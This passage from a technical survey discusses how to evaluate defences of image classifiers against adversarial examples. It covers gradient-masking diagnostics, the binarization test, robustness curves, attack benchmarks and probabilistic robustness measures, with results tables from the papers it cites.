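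The identity is a poor substitute for a step that changes the image a lot, so attackers sometimes train a neural network to imitate the step instead. *Keep It Real* (2025) used both versions of BPDA on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Under these attacks, the robust accuracy of one defence, Hyperprior, collapsed, while that of another, a version of a model called CRDR that produces more realistic images, fell only a little. PGD with CRDR's true gradients was the best attack on CRDR or a close second, as one would expect if the gradients were not masked. At a budget of 16/255, the imitating network sometimes gave a stronger attack than the true gradients, so some masking may occur there.

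For defences that use randomness, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws r₁, …, rₙ:

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(f_rᵢ(x), y)

If the draws are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of n. A hundred draws reduce it to a tenth, but each step of the attack then takes a hundred times as much computation. The resulting perturbation tends to work for most draws, including the fresh one that the defender will make. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to fix the randomness at one value first. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it.

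### Six indicators of a failing attack

Pintor and colleagues turned known ways for an attack to fail, and two that they identified themselves, into six automatic indicators. Each is 1 on an image when the attack shows a particular fault and 0 otherwise:

1. Unavailable gradients. The indicator is 1 if the gradient of the loss has length zero or if computing it produces an error. The repair is BPDA.
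2. Unstable predictions. The program draws 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image and compares their losses Lᵢ with the loss L₀ at the image itself. The indicator is 1 if V = min((1/100) Σ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1) is at least 10%. The repair is EOT.
3. Silent success. The indicator is 1 if the attack passed through a successful perturbation but returned a later one that fails. The repair is to keep the best point found along the way.
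4. Incomplete optimisation. Let B(t) be the best loss found by step t. The indicator is 1 if B changed in the last ten steps by at least 1% of its total change over the attack. The repair is to take more steps or larger ones.
5. Transfer failure. The indicator is 1 if the perturbation fools the substitute model on which the attacker computed it but not the defended model. The repair is to include every part of the defence in the attack.
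6. Unconstrained attack failure. The indicator is 1 if the attack fails even without a budget. The repair is to change the loss so that the search no longer gets stuck.

Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since either fault would make the run useless. They check the next three on the attacked images. If the attack still fails without an explanation, they check the sixth on ten images. For the three indicators checked on ten images, they report a fault if even one image is affected.

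Only the second and fourth indicators need a threshold. For the second, V averaged about 0.02 on an undefended network, 0.41 on the k-winners-take-all network and 1.00 on a defence that randomly transforms images. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the noisy models from the others. Pintor and colleagues set both thresholds low because they consider missing a flawed evaluation worse than questioning a sound one.

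The third fault is a programming error. The PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks, returned the last point it tried, even when an earlier one had succeeded. Evaluators who used that code could have reported too high an accuracy without knowing it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still lists the correctness and consistency of attack code among the things that lack a common standard.

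The fifth and sixth faults are hard to fix automatically. A program can detect that an attack on a substitute model fails against the real one, but a person still has to work out how to attack the real model.

### What the repairs changed

Pintor and colleagues first applied the indicators to an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, using PGD with 100 steps. No indicator fired, and accuracy under attack was 0% for the undefended network and 48% for the adversarially trained one. They then re-evaluated seven defences on 100 test images each. For each defence, they repeated the original attack, ran the two versions of APGD, and fixed any faults the indicators had found.

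| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score differences | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% (transfer) | 51% (transfer) | 70% (transfer) | 1% |
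| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

With 100 images, a difference of one or two percentage points is one or two images, so small gaps in the table mean little.

The large gaps had different causes. Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Computing the loss directly from the scores, without the softmax, reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used ten steps of PGD. Increasing this to 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%.

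The attack on the k-winners-take-all network needed several repairs. A tiny change to the image can alter which values a layer passes on, so the loss changes abruptly even though the model uses no randomness. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which is EOT applied to noise that the attacker adds. They also kept the best point found and took more steps. Together, these changes reduced accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%. The indicators for incomplete optimisation and for failure without a budget still flagged problems on some images, so a longer attack might reduce accuracy further.

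The original evaluators could not compute a gradient through the JPEG compression, so they attacked the model without it. They also used DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation and does not try to make the model confident in its wrong answer, so its adversarial examples transferred poorly to the model with compression. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA and switched to PGD with a loss that favours confident mistakes, and accuracy under attack fell from 74% to 1%. But the model they tested also had a "reverse sigmoid" layer, which another group had designed to mislead attackers who try to copy a model. The fall therefore reflects overcoming both the compression and this layer, and does not isolate the effect of the compression.

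APGD alone would have misled an evaluator in several of these cases. With the cross-entropy loss, it left the distilled network at 99%, a higher figure than the original attack gave. With score differences, it left Yu and colleagues' detector at 68%, because it did nothing to avoid the detector's rejections. An evaluator who ran both versions and took the lower figure would have come within two points of the repaired attack for four of the seven defences. The other three, whose gradients are noisy or blocked, would still have come out at 12% instead of 0%, 28% instead of 9% and 51% instead of 1%. APGD adjusts its step size automatically, but its default form doesn't correct for either problem.

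Pintor and colleagues also ran both versions of APGD on six well-regarded published models, five of them available through RobustBench. All six triggered the sixth indicator. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the other. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong. The search may get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack with a budget of 8/255 never reaches. Pintor and colleagues did not repair the attacks on these models, so their results do not show that the measured accuracies were too high. The indicator does show that something hinders the search, which is a good reason to try another loss.

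### Planting a perturbation for the attack to find

The six indicators look for symptoms of known faults in an attack. The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues instead checks whether the attack can find a successful perturbation, regardless of what fault might prevent it. The test changes the defended model so that such a perturbation is guaranteed to exist, then runs the original attack.

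A typical classifier has many layers that turn the image into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into scores. The test keeps the feature layers, which is where most defences make their changes, and replaces the last layer. For each test image it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many random points well inside the budget around the image. Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew 999, each using no more than 95% of the budget.
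2. Draw one or more points on the edge of the budget. They usually drew a single point at a corner, where every colour value has moved by the full ε.
3. Compute the features of all these points and train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the inner points and one for the edge points.
4. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly. Otherwise the edge point is a planted adversarial example, since it lies within the budget and the new model gives it a different answer.
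5. Run the original attack on the new model and record whether it finds any perturbation that changes the answer.
6. Try random perturbations, about as many as the attack made queries.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The comparison with random search shows whether the task was hard enough to be informative, because success is not evidence of a strong attack if random guesses succeed too.

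Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 512 CIFAR-10 images for each of thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Two of these eleven defences were still unbroken. The first was by Sarkar and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%. Their attack scored 0.04, so it found no successful perturbation, planted or otherwise, on 96% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues then found that the code mistakenly let the model change during the attack, by updating the stored averages that some layers use to rescale their values. They froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and robust accuracy fell to at most 1%.

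The other previously unbroken defence, by Yang and colleagues, tries to detect and reject adversarial images. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. In the ordinary version, the planted point must escape the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely react to the artificial task. In the second version, the attack therefore has to find a point that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

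These two cases are the best evidence for the test, because the low scores led to the discovery of the faults. The other eleven original evaluations were already known to be flawed. The count of eleven out of thirteen therefore measures how often the test detects a bad evaluation, not how often it would wrongly fail an adequate attack on a robust defence.

### The two misses and the difficulty of the test

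The binarization test passed two flawed evaluations. In one, of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the evaluators used a working attack incorrectly. They set it to move away from the model's own answer instead of the correct label, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot reveal this error because its new model always classifies the original image correctly, so the model's answer and the correct label are the same.

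In the other, for a defence by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues could not lower this figure even with 9,999 inner points, but they suspect many more would make the test hard enough.

Each inner point is a place where the new model must keep its original answer, so using more of them leaves less room for successful perturbations. Using more edge points has the opposite effect. The third setting is the position of the boundary between the two answers. Zimmermann and colleagues usually put it 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner point to the planted one, measured in feature space, so that only a small region around the planted point changes the answer.

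They show the effect with Mustafa and colleagues' defence. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, random search, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. FAB was also the only one of these attacks that had reduced the real defence's accuracy below 1%.

The test can be unfairly hard, because the planted perturbation may be harder to find than those the defence left in place. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no setting allows this, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the attack with random search at that setting, and the attack passes only if it does much better. Because the evaluator can ease the test until the attack succeeds, a score means little unless the report also gives the success rate of random search.

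Four of the improved attacks that had broken a defence also failed the test. An attack with an imperfect score can thus be strong enough to refute a claim of robustness, but it may be too weak to measure how much robustness remains.

### A recent defence put through the tests

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that shows how the tests work together on a newer design. The defence gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Separate classifiers read the features at several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that no single layer or class dominates. The defence needs no adversarial training. During development, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran AutoAttack without its setting for randomised models. They also pointed out that perturbations against the model looked like their target class,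 which researchers had previously seen in robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original attack passed the binarization test on just 60% of the images. They also plotted the loss around an image and saw a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the randomness. They then built a stronger attack in stages, using 100 test images and an L∞ budget of 8/255:

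| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more EOT draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from PGD and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest early gain on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then applying the resulting perturbations to the real model. This transfer attack beat the direct attack by more than 20 points, which is strong evidence that CrossMax masks gradients, because a direct attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack on the same model. Averaging over random draws helped further, though Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws per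 step.

Zhang and colleagues' first attack on this defence had a bug. Each stage of the attack limited the perturbation relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The total perturbation could therefore reach ten times the permitted size, and the first version of their report overstated the drop in accuracy. Fort discovered the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images to a file and use a separate program to test them against the original images and the original defence. Checks on failed attacks would not have revealed this bug, because the attack appeared to succeed.

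### Why a passed test does not certify a defence

Each of these tests checks for a result that a sound attack must produce, so an attack that fails one is unsound, at least in that setting. An attack can pass every test and still miss adversarial perturbations in the real model. Pintor and colleagues warn that a more powerful attack may exist even if none of their indicators fires, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs. Passing the binarization test is likewise necessary but not sufficient for an attack to be sound.

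Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a failed test does not show that the defence is ineffective. To refute the defence, an evaluator still has to find adversarial examples, as they did for Sarkar and colleagues' model.

Newer tools mostly try to make the screening faster. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a program that looks for masked gradients before it runs any compute-intensive attack, and reports that 92% of the configurations the program flagged did have masked gradients. That figure doesn't show how many models with masked gradients the program failed to flag, which matters more to an evaluator who wants to rely on a clean result. The paper is by a single independent researcher, and others need to confirm the claim.

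The same problem has appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Researchers had developed defences that change the gradients those attacks depend on, but had tested them with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

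Of these tests, a hard binarization test gives the most useful positive evidence about a partly effective defence. Such a defence may leave only a few successful perturbations around an image, and the test creates much the same situation. An attack that finds the planted perturbation where random search fails can evidently find rare ones. But the planted perturbation lies at the edge of the budget, and a new last layer separates it from nearby points, so the perturbations that a real defence leaves may be harder or easier to find.

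## How does a defence's effect change as the allowed perturbation grows?

Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation for every image is 1/255 without a defence and 6/255 with it. Accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 would be 0% either way, so a test at that budget alone would miss the improvement. To see it, evaluators have to measure accuracy at many budgets and plot the results as a curve.

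### Two plots that look alike

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers and plotted accuracy in two ways. The first plots show accuracy against the perturbation budget, with the number of attack steps or queries held constant. The second show accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the budget held constant, at 8/255 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

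Accuracy under attack falls as either the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps grows. A larger budget can enlarge the set of adversarial examples, while more steps only lengthen the search for them. The plot against budget therefore shows how robust the model is, provided the attack is good enough, whereas the plot against steps mainly shows how well the attack searches.

Dong and colleagues also compare defences by plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps. They consider a model whose accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy reaches zero after 10, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. But gradient masking can cause the same delay, so the delay is not evidence that a defence removed any adversarial perturbations.

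### From distances to a robustness curve

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong on image i, measured in a stated norm. If the model is already wrong on the unaltered image, dᵢ is 0. The robustness curve is the share of N test images whose nearest adversarial example lies beyond the budget:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N

Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting a curve over ε rather than results at a single value. The paper plots error instead of accuracy, so its curves rise.

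For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights in L∞, or by the square root of the sum of the squared weights in L2. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the L2 distance is about 55 times the L∞ distance for every image, so changing the norm stretches the curve but keeps its shape. This does not hold for curved decision boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues placed several points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The L2 curve jumps at 1, but the L∞ curve changes in several steps because the points' L∞ distances differ.

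Deep networks have no such formula, so evaluators estimate dᵢ with a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. FAB and DeepFool are of this kind. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned APGD into another:

1. Estimate the distance as if the model were linear, using the gradient at the image.
2. Take a gradient step and project the result back to within the current radius.
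3. If the perturbation fools the model, record it and shrink the radius towards the size of the smallest success so far. Otherwise, enlarge the radius.
4. Repeat with ever smaller changes to the radius and return the smallest successful perturbation.

An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget from one run per image, since the evaluator only has to count how many of the distances found exceed each budget. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the evaluator has to search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. Either way, the perturbation found is at least as large as the smallest one that would fool the model, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

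Two numbers can summarise the curve. The median distance is the budget at which accuracy has fallen to 50%. The area under the curve is the mean distance, because image i adds 1/N to the curve's height from 0 up to dᵢ:

∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

The mean size of the smallest perturbation that fools a model depends heavily on a few very robust images, while the median does not reflect how large that perturbation is for the more robust half of the images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* adds that the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size depends on accuracy on unaltered images, which makes comparisons unfair between models that differ in that accuracy.

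### Two defences whose curves cross

Consider a model that classifies ten images correctly, and two defences that leave its answers on the unaltered images unchanged.

| | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest adversarial example | 1/255 on all ten | 6/255 on all ten | 3/255 on six, 15/255 on four |
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
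| Median distance | 1/255 | 6/255 | 3/255 |
| Mean distance (area) | 1/255 | 6/255 | 7.8/255 |

The accuracy curves of defences A and B cross at 6/255. Defence A is better at 4/255 and has the larger median, while defence B is better at 8/255 and has the larger area under its curve. All of these figures are correct, but a defender who knows the attacker's budget should use the accuracy at that budget. Testing only at 8/255 would make defence A look no better than no defence, even though it moved the nearest adversarial example six times further away on every image.

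Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that the ranking of two classifiers can switch any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

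### Crossings between trained models

Curves also cross in practice. Risse and colleagues used PGD to estimate the L∞ curves of five small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates. Wong and Kolter's robust-loss method trains on a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Margin regularisation pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

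| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last of the four robust methods at 8/255. An imperfect attack could easily account for the one-point gap between the last two methods at 8/255. The robust loss's 19-point lead over adversarial training at that size is much harder to explain that way.

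Dong and colleagues compared two forms of adversarial training, the PGD version of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. TRADES was more accurate at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. This reversal seems less important because no classifier can be robust on all CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.15 (about 38/255). Risse and colleagues found two images of different classes only 0.27 apart, so the point halfway between them is within 0.135 of both.

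A curve may also show that a defence is tuned to one budget. Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change near 0.1, the budget used in training, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond that distance. A test at 0.1 would make the defence look effective, even though slightly larger perturbations still succeed. Of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget.

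### How close an attack comes to the best known curve

Since every measured curve is an upper bound, the lowest one is the best estimate. In *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, Šircelj and Skočaj take the lower edge of the curves from several attacks as the worst case. Evaluators can get a better estimate by keeping the smallest distance any attack found for each image, because different attacks may work best on different images.

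The benchmark in *AttackBench* (2024) uses such a combined curve to grade attacks. It gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes through the model and keeps the best perturbation found. Let a₀ be the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, A* the area under the combined curve, and A the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀. The attack's optimality on that model is

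(a₀ε₀ − A) / (a₀ε₀ − A*)

An attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the combined curve scores 1. If a₀ is 1, ε₀ is 10/255, A* is 5/255 and A is 6/255, the optimality is 4/5, or 80%. The attack's overall score is its average optimality across models.

*AttackBench* covers more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, and very few beat all competitors. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which summarises results for 102 attacks on nine networks, names four consistently strong ones: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. The implementation matters as much as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD reached an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART, so the weaker version would have produced a much higher curve for the same model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* traces such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

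An optimality of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If masked gradients cause every attack in the pool to miss adversarial examples, the combined curve is too high, but the best attack still scores 100%.

### Whole curves for thirty defences

Scionis and colleagues used optimality to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks. They drew on seven attack methods, with random restarts and versions aimed at particular wrong classes. Starting with an empty combination, their algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised average optimality most per added query, until the total reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the combinations carried over well to new models.

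With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 held-out models for L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. This comparison may slightly favour the combinations. AutoAttack gives accuracy at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. These lines understate AutoAttack's strength wherever the true curve falls below them.

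The comparison at AutoAttack's standard perturbation budgets avoids this problem. On average, accuracy under the combinations was 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack for L2, but 0.2 points higher for L∞. AutoAttack is therefore still slightly better at the L∞ test that most CIFAR-10 papers report. It also often needs fewer queries, using between 192 and 6,691 on these models.

The ranking of the defences changed considerably with the budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking over the range tested. One model trained against three norms at once had 58.9% accuracy at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.3% for a model trained only against L∞ perturbations. Their accuracy curves cross at larger budgets, and the first model has a slightly larger area under its curve. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose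 curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

The Defense Optimality Index ranks defences without requiring a choice of budget. The benchmark is built by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved, and computing the area under the resulting curve. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the benchmark area. Because each area equals a mean distance, the index is the model's mean distance divided by the mean of those largest distances.

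The index can distinguish between models with the same robust accuracy. Two of the CIFAR-10 models, one by Stutz and colleagues and one by Zhong and colleagues, both had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255 in L∞. Their indices were 1.3% and 13.5%, so attacks needed L∞ perturbations about ten times larger on average to fool the second model, even though its designers had trained it against perturbations that change few pixels. But an index depends on the pool and the norm. The model with the highest L∞ index, 87.7%, ranked in the bottom half for every other norm.

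Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries. They would reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This is a sensible screening rule, but it does not prove that the new defence is worse, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

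### Adding the model's confidence

Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes, but the model may become much less confident before that. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, include this loss of confidence in a measure called adversarial hypervolume. For each perturbation size z, they look for the perturbation that leaves the smallest margin between the probability of the correct class and that of the runner-up. If the answer is wrong, the margin counts as zero. The hypervolume is the area under the curve of margin against z, from 0 to the budget, with the budget rescaled to 1. They approximate this area using ten evenly spaced values of z and average it over the test images.

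If a model's margin on an image starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero at half the budget, the area under the margin curve is 0.225. The area under the accuracy curve would be 0.5, regardless of the starting margin. The ten-point approximation of the margin area gives 0.18, because it uses the margin at the far end of each interval.

Hypervolume can distinguish models with nearly equal accuracy. At an L2 budget of 0.5, two ResNet-18 networks had robust accuracies of 76.28% and 76.34%, but hypervolumes of 0.725 and 0.589. The first was Guo and colleagues' own model, whose perturbation budget grew during training. The difference in hypervolume could reflect how confident the models are rather than how large a perturbation is needed to fool them.

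When Guo and colleagues trained their model without extra synthetic images, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, while its hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suggest that the model had become overconfident, and recommend reporting both measures. The problem comes from how hypervolume is defined. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant above 1 leaves the adversarial sets unchanged, but widens the margins on correct answers and so raises the hypervolume.

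Guo and colleagues also intended the measure to detect small gains from weak defences, and tested three of them on an undefended CIFAR-10 network:

| Defence | Accuracy, L2 | Hypervolume, L2 | Accuracy, L∞ | Hypervolume, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 0.1688 | 0.00% | 0.0611 |
| JPEG compression | 7.61% | 0.0521 | 3.19% | 0.0001 |
| Feature squeezing | 3.28% | 0.0418 | 1.61% | 0.0394 |
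| Spatial smoothing | 20.21% | 0.2033 | 5.91% | 0.0105 |

In five of the six comparisons with the undefended network, accuracy rose while hypervolume fell. Guo and colleagues take the results to show that the transformations resist minor noise but not large perturbations. The figures hardly support this, since resistance to small perturbations should have raised the hypervolume. The L∞ figures for JPEG are also hard to reconcile. If 3.19% of images withstood every perturbation up to 8/255, their margins would be at least 0.031, but a hypervolume of 0.0001 requires those margins to average about 0.003 or less. The attack probably did not find the worst perturbation at every size. These results are therefore weak evidence either for or against a partial effect.

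### A weak attack can raise the whole curve

Dong and colleagues' results show how much the measured distance can depend on the attack. Each cell in the table gives the median L∞ distance on CIFAR-10, followed by the accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031). BIM is PGD without a random start. It used approximate or averaged gradients where a defence blocked or randomised them. NES and NATTACK only query the model. NES estimates the gradient from random samples, while NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations that are likely to succeed. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages its predictions.

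| Model | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.002; 0.0% | 0.004; 0.0% | 0.002; 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.030; 48.3% | 0.048; 65.5% | 0.030; 48.6% |
| TRADES | 0.037; 56.8% | 0.055; 66.7% | 0.037; 55.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0.008; 3.2% | 0.001; 2.1% | 0.000; 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 0.018; 23.5% | 0.293; 79.7% | 0.031; 48.6% |

Against JPEG compression, NATTACK found perturbations so small that their median rounds to 0.000. An evaluator who ran only BIM would conclude that the defence had quadrupled the median distance, from 0.002 to 0.008, and would call it partly effective. JPEG compression may still have removed other perturbations, but there is no longer evidence that it made the nearest ones more distant. For the random self-ensemble, the median under NES is sixteen times the median under BIM, because the defence's random outputs make NES's gradient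 estimates inaccurate.

For the two adversarially trained models, BIM and NATTACK give the same median to three decimal places. BIM uses gradients and NATTACK doesn't, so their agreement is good evidence that the increase in distance is real. Evaluators need both kinds of attack for this check. Scionis and colleagues concede that their pool of attacks, all gradient-based, does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

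Minimum-norm attacks also remove one of the usual warning signs of a weak attack, because their measured success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. Each image counts as broken at every budget above the smallest perturbation the attack found for it. The accuracy curve therefore slopes smoothly downwards even if the attack missed much smaller perturbations on every image.

### Distance to the nearest perturbation is not a count

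A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the L2 distance from an image to the boundary determines what share of the perturbations within an L2 budget succeed (ignoring the limits on colour values). A deep network's boundary can bend, in which case the distance doesn't determine this share. Suppose two models both have their nearest adversarial perturbation at 4/255 on every image. For one model, this perturbation is at the tip of a very thin region of successful perturbations, and almost no others within 8/255 succeed. For the other, a broad region of successful perturbations begins at 4/255. Both models have the same robustness curve, and therefore the same median distance and area under the curve.

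The same problem affects Olivier and Raj's hypothetical defence that removes 99% of successful perturbations. If the remaining 1% includes the nearest one for every image, the curve does not move. An unchanged curve therefore does not show that a defence is ineffective, although a defence is at least partly effective if it lowers no distances and a sound attack finds that it raises some. Plotting adversarial sparsity against the budget can reveal differences that the robustness curve misses, because sparsity also depends on perturbations beyond the nearest one.

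## What share of random perturbations fools the model?

The most direct way to estimate what share of perturbations fool the model is to draw them at random from within the budget and count how many do. This measures resistance to random noise well, but random draws miss most adversarial sets, even those that an attacker with gradients could reach in one step.

### Probabilistic robustness and its tolerance level

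Let v(x) be the share of random perturbations within the budget that make the model wrong on image x. The image's probabilistic robustness is 1 − v(x). Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, add a tolerance level ρ and count an image as robust if v(x) is at most ρ. For N test images,

ProbAcc(ρ) = (number of images with v(x) ≤ ρ) / N

With ρ = 0.01, an image counts as robust if the model answers correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. Setting ρ to 0 almost requires that no perturbation fool the model, but it still allows adversarial sets without volume, such as a single point, because random draws hit them with probability zero.

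Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives up accuracy to guard against a few rare perturbations. Their own method draws many random perturbations of each training image and minimises the average loss over the worst ones, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). They tested it on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered images | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under PGD |
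|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method that did best against random perturbations did worst against PGD. For almost 88% of the images, at least 99% of random perturbations didn't fool the model, but PGD found one that did.

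### A scale from average to worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two extremes without a cut-off. They raise the loss L to a power q, average it over random perturbations, and take the q-th root:

(E[Lᵠ])^(1/q)

At q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, high losses count for more, and the measure approaches the worst loss within the budget. For example, if the loss is 10 for one perturbation in a million and 0.1 for the rest, the measure is about 0.1 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100.

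Plain sampling estimates the measure poorly at large q because it rarely draws the perturbations that matter most. Rice and colleagues instead use a gradient-guided sampler that increasingly favours high-loss perturbations as it runs. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, 500 plain draws gave an estimate of 1.216 and the guided sampler gave 4.991. Both were far below the worst case, since PGD found a loss of 18.142.

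The ranking of two networks can also change quickly as q rises. At q = 1, the standard network had a lower loss than a PGD-trained one (0.453 against 0.733), but at q = 10 its loss was higher (0.841 against 0.734). Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because its values have no clear relationship to a robustness property. The objection is fair, since q = 100 lacks the plain meaning of a 1% tolerance. But a 1% tolerance leaves out the rare perturbations that affect the result at higher values of q.

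### Why random draws miss most adversarial sets

A simple calculation, not taken from these papers, illustrates how rare successful perturbations can be. If the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at 18% of the L2 budget ε, a random perturbation of length ε in 3,072 dimensions crosses it when the perturbation's component towards the boundary exceeds 0.18ε.

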